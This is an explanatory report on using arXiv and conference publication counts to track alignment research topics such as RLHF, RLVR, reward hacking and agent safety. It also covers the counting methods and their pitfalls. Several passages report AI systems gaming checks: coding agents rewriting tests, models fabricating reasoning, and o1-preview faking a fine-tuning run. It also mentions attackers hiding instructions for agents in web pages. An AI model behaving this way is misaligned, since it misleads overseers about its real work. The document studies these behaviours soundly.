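# Tracking AI alignment research topics through arXiv and conference publications

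## Alignment research topics and how publications are counted

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Its researchers publish mostly on arXiv, an open repository where authors post papers without waiting for peer review, and at large machine-learning conferences, which select papers by peer review. Both leave a public, dated record of titles and abstracts, so anyone can track how many papers address a given problem each year. Bibliometrics is the measurement of research through its publications, citations and authors.

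Publication counts can show whether alignment research has shifted from preference learning, the technique behind the first popular chatbots, toward reasoning, reward hacking and the safety of AI agents since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The result depends on how each topic is defined and on the counting method.

### The topics

A language model fresh from its first training, on a large body of text, continues a passage instead of answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the example of a model prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then runs on into executive orders and facts about the calendar. Developers correct this in post-training, a series of further training stages. Preference learning is the part of post-training that uses judgements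 of which outputs are better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers train the model to follow instructions, then collect people's choices between answers and fit a reward model that predicts those choices, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn a higher predicted score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the goal of the last step in a form equivalent to this:

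maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the model in training, π, has drifted from its starting version, π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Some preference methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do not use a separate reward model, so a search for "RLHF" alone misses some papers on preference learning.

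Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with an automatic check. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes an open family of language models, introduced the name for a method that rewards an answer only when the check confirms it is correct. The method suits mathematics problems with known results and programs that must pass tests. RLVR is the usual way to make reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a trial version, R1-Zero, whose training rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length.

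Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers intended. It can arise in both RLHF and RLVR, because each replaces what people want with something easier to measure. Wang and colleagues describe it as training that shifts a model toward outputs with a high measured reward but a lower true value. Under RLHF, the typical signs are padded or flattering answers. Under RLVR, a model may guess the result and fabricate the reasoning, and a coding agent may rewrite the tests its program has to pass. Researchers also use "reward gaming", "reward overoptimization", "specification gaming" and "reward tampering" for the same or closely related problems, which makes the topic hard to find by keyword.

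Agent safety concerns AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model combined with a memory and modules for perceiving and acting on its surroundings. Filtering a model's text cannot undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email. Agents also read web pages and messages in which an attacker can hide instructions. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when given tools, with no special prompt to defeat its safeguards. They catalogue 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, of which only two date from 2023, and the sharpest growth came in 2025. The output of benchmarks has therefore increased, but these counts don't show how agent safety research grew relative to other topics.

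These topics overlap heavily. Li and colleagues classify reward hacking under agent safety, as a form of goal misalignment, while Wang and colleagues treat agent misbehaviour as a form of reward hacking. The paper on the full R1 model is even harder to classify. DeepSeek-AI used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models for general questions, including one fitted to 66,000 preference pairs. The team used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The paper therefore belongs to reasoning, preference learning and arguably reward hacking. It is less clear whether it belongs to RLHF, since another language model, rather than a human, judged the preference pairs.

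More ordinary papers are hard to classify for the same reason. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) combines a supposedly rising topic with a supposedly declining one, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) pairs reward hacking with verifiable rewards. If a paper can have several labels, the first of these counts toward both the rising and the declining topic. If each paper gets only one label, someone has to decide which topic matters more.

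### Why late 2024 is the dividing line

OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The accompanying research post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that the full o1 model solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt at each, against 12% for GPT-4o. In November, *Tülu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). DeepSeek (2025) released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, publishing the model's weights and a technical report under a licence that let others reuse them. The ideas behind these models were older, but a lecture accompanying Lambert's textbook, RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, credits o1 and R1 with making them mainstream and shifting the focus of post-training.

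There were also several reasons to expect alignment research to shift. OpenAI presented the chain of thought as a safety tool, since developers could read it for signs that a model was manipulating its user. This made the chain of thought a new subject for alignment research, but OpenAI said the approach works only if the written reasoning is faithful to the model's actual process and developers don't train user preferences into it. The same post mentioned instances of reward hacking in the safety tests.

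*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, soon collected more examples. In one, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model. After several failures, o1-preview changed the script to copy an existing model and add random noise to its weights, imitating the effect of training. Nearly all the examples in the post came from models trained with extensive reinforcement learning. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often reward hacking happens, but they explain why people expected more papers on the subject. Another LessWrong post, *Scaling inference*, concluded that using more computation when a model answers was probably here to stay and would be a crucial consideration for the safety of advanced AI.

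The speaker in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, accepts that greater capability makes alignment harder but doubts that the problem is fundamentally different. He describes an "old story", in which developers align a pretrained model by RLHF and understand fairly well what they are doing, and a newer one about goal-driven agents that are much harder to align. In his view, heavy reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking. The lecture on reasoning models lists freedom from RLHF's reward-hacking problems among the advantages of mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues dispute that, arguing that a check of the final answer ignores how the model reached it.

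The disagreement affects what a publication count could show. If the old problems have only grown worse, researchers may keep studying them with newer models, and a classifier that sorts abstracts by topic might detect little change.

### The steps of a count

To track a research topic through publications, researchers choose a set of papers, define the topic, decide which papers belong to it, divide by a total and compare the results over time. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) follows all of these steps. It covers main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of 69,344 papers collected, 54 had no usable abstract, which left 69,290. A language model then used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to exactly one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Dividing the number of safety papers each year by that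 year's total gives safety's annual share, which can be compared across years.

The choice of venues shapes the result, and so does the definition of safety, which Silva calls the study's main design decision. A less obvious influence is the rule of one class per paper, which makes the four shares always add up to 100%, so one class's share can rise only if another's falls. When a paper can have several labels, the shares can add up to more than 100%, and the share for reward hacking can rise without any fall in the share for RLHF. A chart based on one class per paper will therefore tend to look like a shift from one topic to another even when researchers have only begun to combine them.

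Some studies count safety papers without dividing by the total number of AI papers. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed literature for AI terms together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search produced 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential works added 117. They kept 383 after screening titles and abstracts, then full texts. They report that the yearly number of papers has grown since 2016, but their figures cannot separate this growth from the growth of AI research in general. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, ten months before o1-preview, so it covers the field only before that model's release.

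### Precision and recall

A count is the number of papers that a method assigns to a topic, and a share is that count divided by a stated total. Mistakes by the classifier, the model or rule that assigns papers to topics, affect both. Precision and recall measure these mistakes. Precision is the fraction of the selected papers that are actually on the topic, and recall is the fraction of all papers on the topic that the classifier selects.

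In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers, 50 are about reward hacking. The classifier selects 60 papers, 40 of them correctly.

| | Truly on the topic | Not on the topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not selected | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The true share is 5%, but the classifier reports 6%, and the figures are linked by a simple rule:

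measured share = true share × recall ÷ precision

If a classifier's precision and recall stay the same from year to year, the measured share is wrong by a constant factor, but its trend is still right. A change in either can distort the trend. Suppose the next 1,000 papers again include 50 on reward hacking, but authors now use new words for it. The classifier finds only 30 of them and wrongly selects 20 others. The measured share drops from 6% to 5%, although the true share hasn't changed. The new figure equals the true share only because the 20 missed papers and the 20 wrongly selected ones cancel out.

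Precision is fairly easy to check, since someone can read the 60 selected papers. Checking recall requires searching the 940 rejected papers for misses. Only one in 94 of them is a miss, so a small random sample may well contain none. Both measures also depend on people agreeing about which papers are on the topic, and they often will not agree when topics overlap this much.

### Growing in number, shrinking in share

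Silva's ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers with usable abstracts in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. If a topic grew from 200 papers to 400 over that period, its share would fall from 2.9% to 2.0%. It would need about 580 papers in 2025 to maintain its share.

A topic's share of papers can shrink even while more people than ever are working on it. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) sorts papers from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, into 113 topics. It compares each topic's share in the two years before a given paper with its share in the three years after. For the ordinary papers used as a comparison group, the share shrank on average, which the study attributes to the growing volume of submissions.

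A topic's share of papers can rise or fall over the same period depending on which total is used. Suppose a field publishes 5,000 papers in one year, including 100 on alignment, 40 of which are on RLHF. A few years later it publishes 10,000, including 600 on alignment, 120 of which are on RLHF. RLHF has fallen from 40% to 20% of alignment papers but risen from 0.8% to 1.2% of all papers.

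## Which papers enter the count

Most researchers who count alignment papers look for them on arXiv, in conference proceedings or in a database that merges many sources. The same paper can appear in all three, sometimes under a different year in each. Some important writing on alignment is missing from all of them.

### arXiv

arXiv is the quickest of these sources. Authors choose their papers' subject categories, which arXiv's editors sometimes revise, according to ETO's *Documentation*, the guide to a research database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. arXiv has no category for alignment, so authors file papers on it mostly under Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, or Computation and Language.

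Many papers are listed under more than one category. Contaldi (2026), a physicist who directed an AI agent to analyse arXiv's submission records, found 6,008 papers listed under Artificial Intelligence in September 2026, 5,730 under Machine Learning and 2,880 under Computation and Language. Adding these figures would count some papers two or three times.

The categories have also grown at different rates. Between January 2022 and November 2025, Contaldi's fitted growth rate was 47% a year for Artificial Intelligence, 44% for Computation and Language and 18% for Machine Learning. If papers on reward hacking had grown by 30% a year, their share of Artificial Intelligence papers would have fallen by about 11% a year, while their share of Machine Learning papers would have risen by about 10%.

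Total arXiv submissions are an even less stable baseline. Boboris (2026) reported 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Contaldi dates the latest acceleration to between December 2025 and February 2026 and finds no sign of it in the Artificial Intelligence or Computation and Language categories. The acceleration was strongest in mathematics, where papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. An alignment topic's share of arXiv could therefore have fallen in 2026 because mathematicians were posting more. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which makes later months hard to compare with earlier ones.

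More papers on a topic usually mean that more people are writing about it. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) compared arXiv preprints, ICLR conference submissions, and papers in the computer science index DBLP. In all three, growth in the number of publishing authors explained nearly all the growth in papers.

### arXiv's 2025 rule on review and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them to arXiv. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Whether the rule is new or just more strictly enforced, it affects a count because moderators now turn away papers that they would previously have let through.

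Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated how many papers the rule could affect. They used a language model to classify 138,244 computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 as reviews or other papers, based on their titles and abstracts. They counted surveys and position papers as reviews. On a hand-labelled test set, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92%. Reviews made up 49.2% of the sampled papers in Computers and Society, 15.8% in Artificial Intelligence, 9.4% in Computation and Language and 5.7% in Machine Learning. These figures are upper limits on the loss, since authors can still post reviews that have passed peer review.

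Elazar and Antoniak also list safety among the topics with a much higher rate of reviews than others, so the rule can change safety's share of papers. Suppose arXiv receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 are reviews and 100 are about safety, with 30 papers in both groups. Safety's share is 10%. Without the reviews, 70 of the remaining 900 papers are about safety, so its share drops to 7.8% even though researchers are doing the same work.

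The rule therefore means that, in any series that mixes reviews with other papers, counts from November 2025 onward can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Researchers can fix this by removing reviews from every year, but they then depend on a classifier to find them.

The size of the break is uncertain. Contaldi found that from December 2025 to September 2026, Artificial Intelligence submissions were about 5% below their earlier trend, which could be chance, and Computation and Language submissions were 21% below theirs. Missing reviews may explain some of the gap in Computation and Language, but reviews made up less than a tenth of that category, and its growth had already slowed before the rule.

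The rule also does not remove most machine-written papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that language models generated 28.2% of computer science review papers in 2025 and 18.9% of other papers. Because the other papers are far more numerous, they include almost six times as many generated papers as the reviews do. In May 2026, arXiv tightened its rules again by introducing one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it (ETV Bharat, 2026).

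These changes all came well after the release of o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. They don't affect a comparison of 2024 with the first ten months of 2025, but a comparison that extends into 2026 needs a correction for them.

### Conference proceedings and OpenReview

Conferences offer a smaller set of papers that reviewers have selected. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025 and left out arXiv. They argued that unreviewed preprints may not represent a research community well. They also wanted to avoid counting a paper twice, since many authors post a preprint while they wait for a conference's decision.

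Leaving out arXiv makes a count less current. Of the three main machine-learning conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR), only ICLR contributed papers to Roytburg and Miller's 2025 figures, because the indexes they used did not yet include the 2025 proceedings of the other two.

Researchers can often get papers sooner from OpenReview, the website these conferences use to manage submissions and reviews, but they then have to check each paper's status. Under NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025*, accepted papers become public after the decisions, and authors have two weeks to opt to make their rejected papers public too. Anyone who downloads every visible paper will therefore mix the accepted papers with an unrepresentative sample of the rejected ones. Counting submissions instead of accepted papers measures what researchers worked on before reviewers made their selection.

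The count also depends on which conference tracks it includes. In 2025, NeurIPS had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks and a new one for position papers, and ICML also handled position papers separately. Counting only the main track leaves all of these out, which could exclude a good deal of agent safety research, since much of it consists of benchmarks. Adding workshops could count some papers twice, because NeurIPS lets authors submit papers they have already presented at a workshop.

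### Submission deadlines

A conference paper reflects work that its authors finished before the submission deadline, often in the previous calendar year. The full-paper deadlines for the 2025 meetings were 1 October 2024 for ICLR, 30 January 2025 for ICML and 15 May 2025 for NeurIPS. ICLR's *Call for Papers* for 2026 set a deadline of 24 September 2025. Authors submitting to these meetings had very different amounts of time to respond to the releases of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025.

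| Conference | Full papers due | Time since o1-preview | Time since DeepSeek-R1 | Conference dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 1 October 2024 | 19 days | Not yet released | 24–28 April 2025 |
| ICML 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 140 days | 10 days | 13–19 July 2025 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 245 days | 115 days | 2–7 December 2025 |
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 377 days | 247 days | 2026 |

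Authors submitting to ICLR 2025 had time to add a test of o1-preview to a nearly finished paper, but hardly enough to start a project because of it. They could not have used R1 before the deadline, although they could mention it in the final versions due on 14 March 2025. ICML 2025 was the first of these conferences whose papers could report whole projects prompted by o1. R1 came out three days before ICML's deadline for abstracts, so it can't have changed the topics of many papers there.

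NeurIPS 2025 was the first conference to give authors a realistic amount of time to respond to R1. They also had reason to do so, because reviewers could reject a submission for comparing badly with work that had appeared online by 1 March 2025, which included R1.

A single total for 2025 therefore combines papers written before and after the reasoning models. Suppose reward hacking makes up 2% of 4,000 papers at ICLR, 2% of 3,000 at ICML and 6% of 5,000 at NeurIPS. The combined share is 3.7%, which hides the tripling between the ICML and NeurIPS deadlines. Adding another conference with an early deadline would lower the figure further. Silva's figure for 2025 has this problem because it pools conferences from across the year.

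Plotting each conference by its submission deadline avoids the mixture. Comparing ICLR 2025 with ICLR 2026 is useful for testing whether topics changed, because the venue is the same and the deadlines fell almost four months before R1's release and eight months after it.

arXiv's dates allow finer comparisons, by month or even by day, but they don't always show when authors finished the work. ICML and NeurIPS both allow preprints, so one team may post its paper before submitting it and another may wait for the decision. Two papers from the same round of submissions can be many months apart on arXiv.

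### Merged databases and duplicate papers

Merged databases cover far more than arXiv or conference publications alone. ETO's Merged Academic Corpus contains over 280 million scholarly articles from arXiv, The Lens, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The corpus covers every academic field, so ETO uses a trained classifier to identify the articles on AI safety.

Because the sources overlap, ETO has to recognise when two records describe the same article. ETO first removes punctuation, numbers, accents and spaces from titles and abstracts. It excludes from the matching any record whose title, abstract or DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, occurs more than ten times, because such records cause many false matches. It then treats two records as duplicates if they meet any one of these conditions:

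- They share at least two of the following: title, abstract, list of references and DOI.
- They share one of those, and also the year or the authors' surnames.
- Their titles and abstracts are almost identical, as measured by a compact digital fingerprint of the text, and they have the same year.

A team might post a paper on arXiv in October 2024 and present it at ICLR in April 2025. If the title stays the same, ETO merges the two records because the title and surnames match. But if the team changes the title, rewrites the abstract and adds references after review, the records share only the surnames. The fingerprint test can't join them either, since one record is from 2024 and the other from 2025, so the paper counts twice, once in each year.

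When ETO merges records, it keeps the earliest year. Our example paper then belongs to 2024 in the Merged Academic Corpus but to 2025 in a count of conference proceedings. The same trend can therefore appear a year earlier in one chart than in the other, even if both are correct by their own rules.

Peer-reviewed papers also can't be reliably selected by the venue in the merged record. If the sources give several venues for one article, ETO keeps the name that comes last in dictionary order, regardless of which version reviewers accepted. Across the whole database, 51% of articles also have no abstract, which leaves a classifier with little more than a title.

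Delayed data is the biggest problem in counting papers published since reasoning models appeared. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, because publications and their details take time to reach its sources. As of late 2026, those years are 2025 and 2026, which make up almost the whole period, and the tables on ETO's *AI safety* page still end in 2024.

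An apparent fall in the newest years may therefore mean only that some papers have not yet been added to the database. Dividing by the number of all AI papers helps if safety papers are added as quickly as the rest. But if preprints are added before journal articles, counts for the newest years will favour topics that researchers tend to post on arXiv. Some work is never added. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* notes that its AI safety counts omit articles published only in Chinese and research that organisations keep private.

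### Research outside these sources

Alignment researchers also publish in company posts, technical reports and online forums. A count of arXiv papers or conference proceedings would exclude OpenAI's post on o1 and the LessWrong post that collected examples of reward hacking. Such writing often appears first, so leaving it out can make a topic seem to emerge later than it did.

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched company websites as well as arXiv. They covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if a company had published it on its website or if the first author gave the company as an affiliation. The paper also had to concern "safe AI development", which they defined as making systems unlikely to pose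 large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They read the titles and abstracts of the 80 papers that qualified and assigned each to the category that fit best, using a language model to check their choices.

| Topic | Papers | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
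| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The study ended six weeks before the release of o1-preview, so it gives a useful picture of laboratory research before reasoning models. Human feedback was the largest topic by a wide margin. That category is broader than RLHF because it also covers feedback from AI systems and methods such as debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. Reward hacking had no category of its own, so work on it would have gone into one of the others. A later study using the same categories could miss a rise in that work.

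With only 80 papers, moving one paper changes a topic's share by more than one percentage point, so small mistakes in collection matter. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version after faulty code excluded relevant arXiv papers. The corrected version still leaves out unpublished work and anything the companies released in a form other than a paper. Companies may hold back results that would help competitors or attackers, and Delaney and colleagues suspect that this affects some topics more than others. Interpretability research, for example, is fairly safe to publish, while some research on attacks against models is not.

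*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, includes company posts but measures only the share of work that is about safety. Its author collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. The author used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then labelled each item as safety or not and fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

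The author admits that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while publishing more about its products. The companies' outputs are also hard to compare, because a blog post on a company's front page differs from an entry in a list of papers. The results don't show which safety topics rose or fell. Titles alone can also mislead. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* discusses safety, but nothing in its title suggests this.

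## Counting papers by keyword

A keyword count assigns a paper to a topic if its text contains at least one term from a list. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) counted papers this way in eleven areas of AI safety, ethics and policy. To count toward reward hacking, a paper had to contain "AI" and at least one of "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming". The study lists every query, so readers can check which terms are missing. The reward hacking query, for example, leaves out "specification gaming", which many researchers use as another name for reward hacking.

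### From a list of terms to a rate

Researchers usually start with terms from earlier studies and then prune them. To count AI papers in general, *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) took terms from 20 earlier bibliometric studies. Its author and an AI expert then rejected much of the list, including "big data" and "information retrieval", which would have brought in too many papers on other subjects.

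In most databases an asterisk stands for any ending, so "align*" in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search matched both "aligned" and "alignment". The stem "reward hack*" finds "reward hacks" and "reward hacked", but "hack*" alone would also find "hackathon". Stems don't cover spelling differences, so a list needs both "optimization" and "optimisation", and "post-training" with and without its hyphen.

The researchers then choose which part of each paper to search. Terms in a title or abstract usually reflect the paper's topic, while a term in the full text may appear only once, in a paragraph on related work. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms that language models may overuse. The terms were about a tenth as common in abstracts as in full texts. A few became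 more common in full texts between 2021 and 2025 but less common in abstracts, so a study that switches between abstracts and full texts partway through can create a false trend. Thelwall and Kousha also removed the reference lists, which kept articles from matching a term just by citing a paper with that term in its title.

Some researchers recorded only whether each article contained a term, so an article that used it forty times counted once. This method suits a count of papers on a topic. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) instead measured uses per million words, which lets a few repetitive papers raise the figure.

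Finally, researchers convert the count to a rate. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reported monthly word frequencies per 10,000 arXiv abstracts, so February 2018, with 10,593 papers, could be compared with October 2024, which had 24,226.

### Words with several meanings

Many words that alignment researchers use are also common in other fields. In reinforcement learning, any program that learns by trial and error is an "agent", and nearly every paper mentions a "reward". "Alignment" can refer to matching DNA sequences, or matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation. "Safety" may concern road traffic or medicines. "Agent" was already prominent in the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh collected up to November 2023, mostly in work on reinforcement learning. A rise in papers mentioning "agent" since then therefore combines those that use this older meaning with those that use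 the newer one, a language model that uses tools.

Only 14% of the papers found by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad search survived their screening. Some of the rejected papers did concern safety but applied only to one narrow domain, so not all of them were cases where a search term had a different meaning. Among the papers they kept, the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a traditional concern of robust statistics. They deliberately count this work as AI safety, but someone interested in alignment would probably leave it out.

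"Robust" is also an unreliable keyword because language models seem to use it often. Thelwall and Kousha found it in 16.7% of full texts in 2021, 28.6% in 2024 and 41.8% in 2025. They caution that new research topics can also make a word more common, but a change this large across all of science is unlikely to reflect a boom in robustness research. Repeating a search for "robust*" today would return many papers that contain the word only because a chatbot supplied it.

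This problem is much smaller for technical terms. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) found that the words that became unusually common during the Covid pandemic were almost all related to papers' subjects, such as "respiratory", while those that did so in 2024 were almost all related to style. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* found slightly over a thousand affected words among the tens of millions of distinct words in its data. "Reward hacking" is therefore a safer search term than "robust".

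Searching for phrases and requiring context words also removes false matches, but it excludes some relevant papers. For value alignment, Juric and colleagues required "value alignment" or "alignment problem", plus both "artificial" and "ethics", so a technical paper that never mentioned ethics would not match. They adjusted their queries until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant, which tests precision, but they gave no figure for recall. They acknowledged that their queries could overcount or undercount papers.

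### Different words for one idea

A search can also miss papers that use another name for the topic. *A Semi-Automated Solution Approach Recommender for a Given Use Case* (2023) measured this in a search for AI papers about cancer. The Scopus database returned 92 papers for "oncology" and 746 for "cancer", but the second set included only 64 of the first 92.

Published keyword lists also cover different names for reward hacking:

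| Term | Juric and colleagues | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Specification gaming | No | Yes |
| Reward tampering | Yes | No |
| Wireheading | Yes | No |
| Reward gaming | Yes | No |
| Tool-call hacking | No | No |

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) introduced the term "tool-call hacking" for a form of reward hacking in AI agents that search for information. A title search for "reward hacking" would miss this paper, but a full-text search would find it because its background section uses the older term.

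Adding every synonym to the list only partly solves the problem, because researchers disagree about which terms are synonyms. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for flaws that a model learns to exploit during training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

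*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classifies wireheading, in which an AI system interferes with the measurement of its own reward, as a subset of reward hacking. The paper argues that better-designed rewards may stop ordinary reward hacking, but that preventing wireheading requires denying the system control over its reward signal. A keyword list that includes both terms is therefore suitable for counting papers on reward hacking as a whole, but not for tracking work on either solution.

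### Changes of vocabulary

Synonyms do the most damage to a trend when researchers move from one to another. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers in 2024 and another 10,000 in 2026, and 100 papers in each year are about reward hacking. Only the wording of their abstracts changes:

| Wording in the abstract | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Reward hacking" | 30 | 60 |
| "Specification gaming" only | 40 | 20 |
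| Neither term | 30 | 20 |
| All papers on the problem | 100 | 100 |

The number of papers found by searching for "reward hacking" doubles from 30 to 60 per 10,000, although the amount of research hasn't changed. The count rises because the search's recall increases from 30% to 60%. Checking precision wouldn't reveal this error, since every paper found is relevant. Searching for both terms reduces the apparent growth to 14%, from 70 papers per 10,000 to 80. The remaining error comes from authors who previously described the problem without using either name and now use one.

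Terminology in preference learning has already changed once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers originally used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" and later introduced "RLHF" as an alternative. A 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, often cited as a founding work of RLHF, used the older name. Part of the early growth in the use of "RLHF" therefore came from the change in terminology.

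The vocabulary has since become more varied. Lambert writes that RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023 but is now only one part of post-training, within a stage he calls "preference fine-tuning". *Value Drifts* (2025) calls that stage "preference optimization" and covers three methods, one of which is RLHF in the usual sense. Neither *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) nor *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) has "RLHF" in its title. A falling count for "RLHF" could therefore reflect less research on preference learning, or the same research under other names.

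"Post-training" is a poor replacement as a search term because it also covers RLVR. If work on preference learning shrank while work on RLVR grew, the count for "post-training" could rise and hide the shift. The term also matches papers on post-training quantization, a way of compressing finished models. As *Scientometrics and Science Studies* (2015) points out, a word's frequency and its meaning can change independently. More specific phrases, such as "preference optimization", "preference tuning" and "preference data", work better, but someone has to keep updating the list as authors invent new ones.

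### Adding a language-model check

Roytburg and Miller took 114 AI safety keywords and 102 AI ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields and had two graduate researchers review the lists. They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. They instructed the model to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field, and datasets or surveys without a new contribution to safety or ethics.

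| Source | All papers | After keywords | After language model | Kept by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (language research) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
| Three safety and ethics conferences | 1,603 | 1,518 | 1,461 | 96% |
| Total as stated | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 54% |

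The stated total after the keyword stage is 85 higher than the sum of the rows. This discrepancy is small, and the differences between conferences matter more. Keywords matched 13% of the papers at NeurIPS but only about 6% at ICLR and ICML, which publish similar research. The model then rejected almost half of the NeurIPS matches and almost none of the ICLR matches. Differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so anyone comparing these three conferences would need to check the keyword stage more closely.

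The keyword lists help explain the large number of false matches. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in many machine-learning papers unrelated to safety. The ethics list includes "transparency" and "copyright".

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The keywords found 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. These figures probably overstate recall, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The safety keywords also matched 41.3% of the papers that weren't on safety, and the ethics keywords matched 56% of those that weren't on ethics. These false-positive rates can't be typical of ordinary conference papers, given how few NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. Much of the difference may come from safety papers that matched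 ethics keywords and ethics papers that matched safety keywords.

Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions, 40 each from ACL 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022. They agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One agreed with the model at 0.91 and the other at 0.94. The model therefore seems about as reliable as a person at removing false matches.

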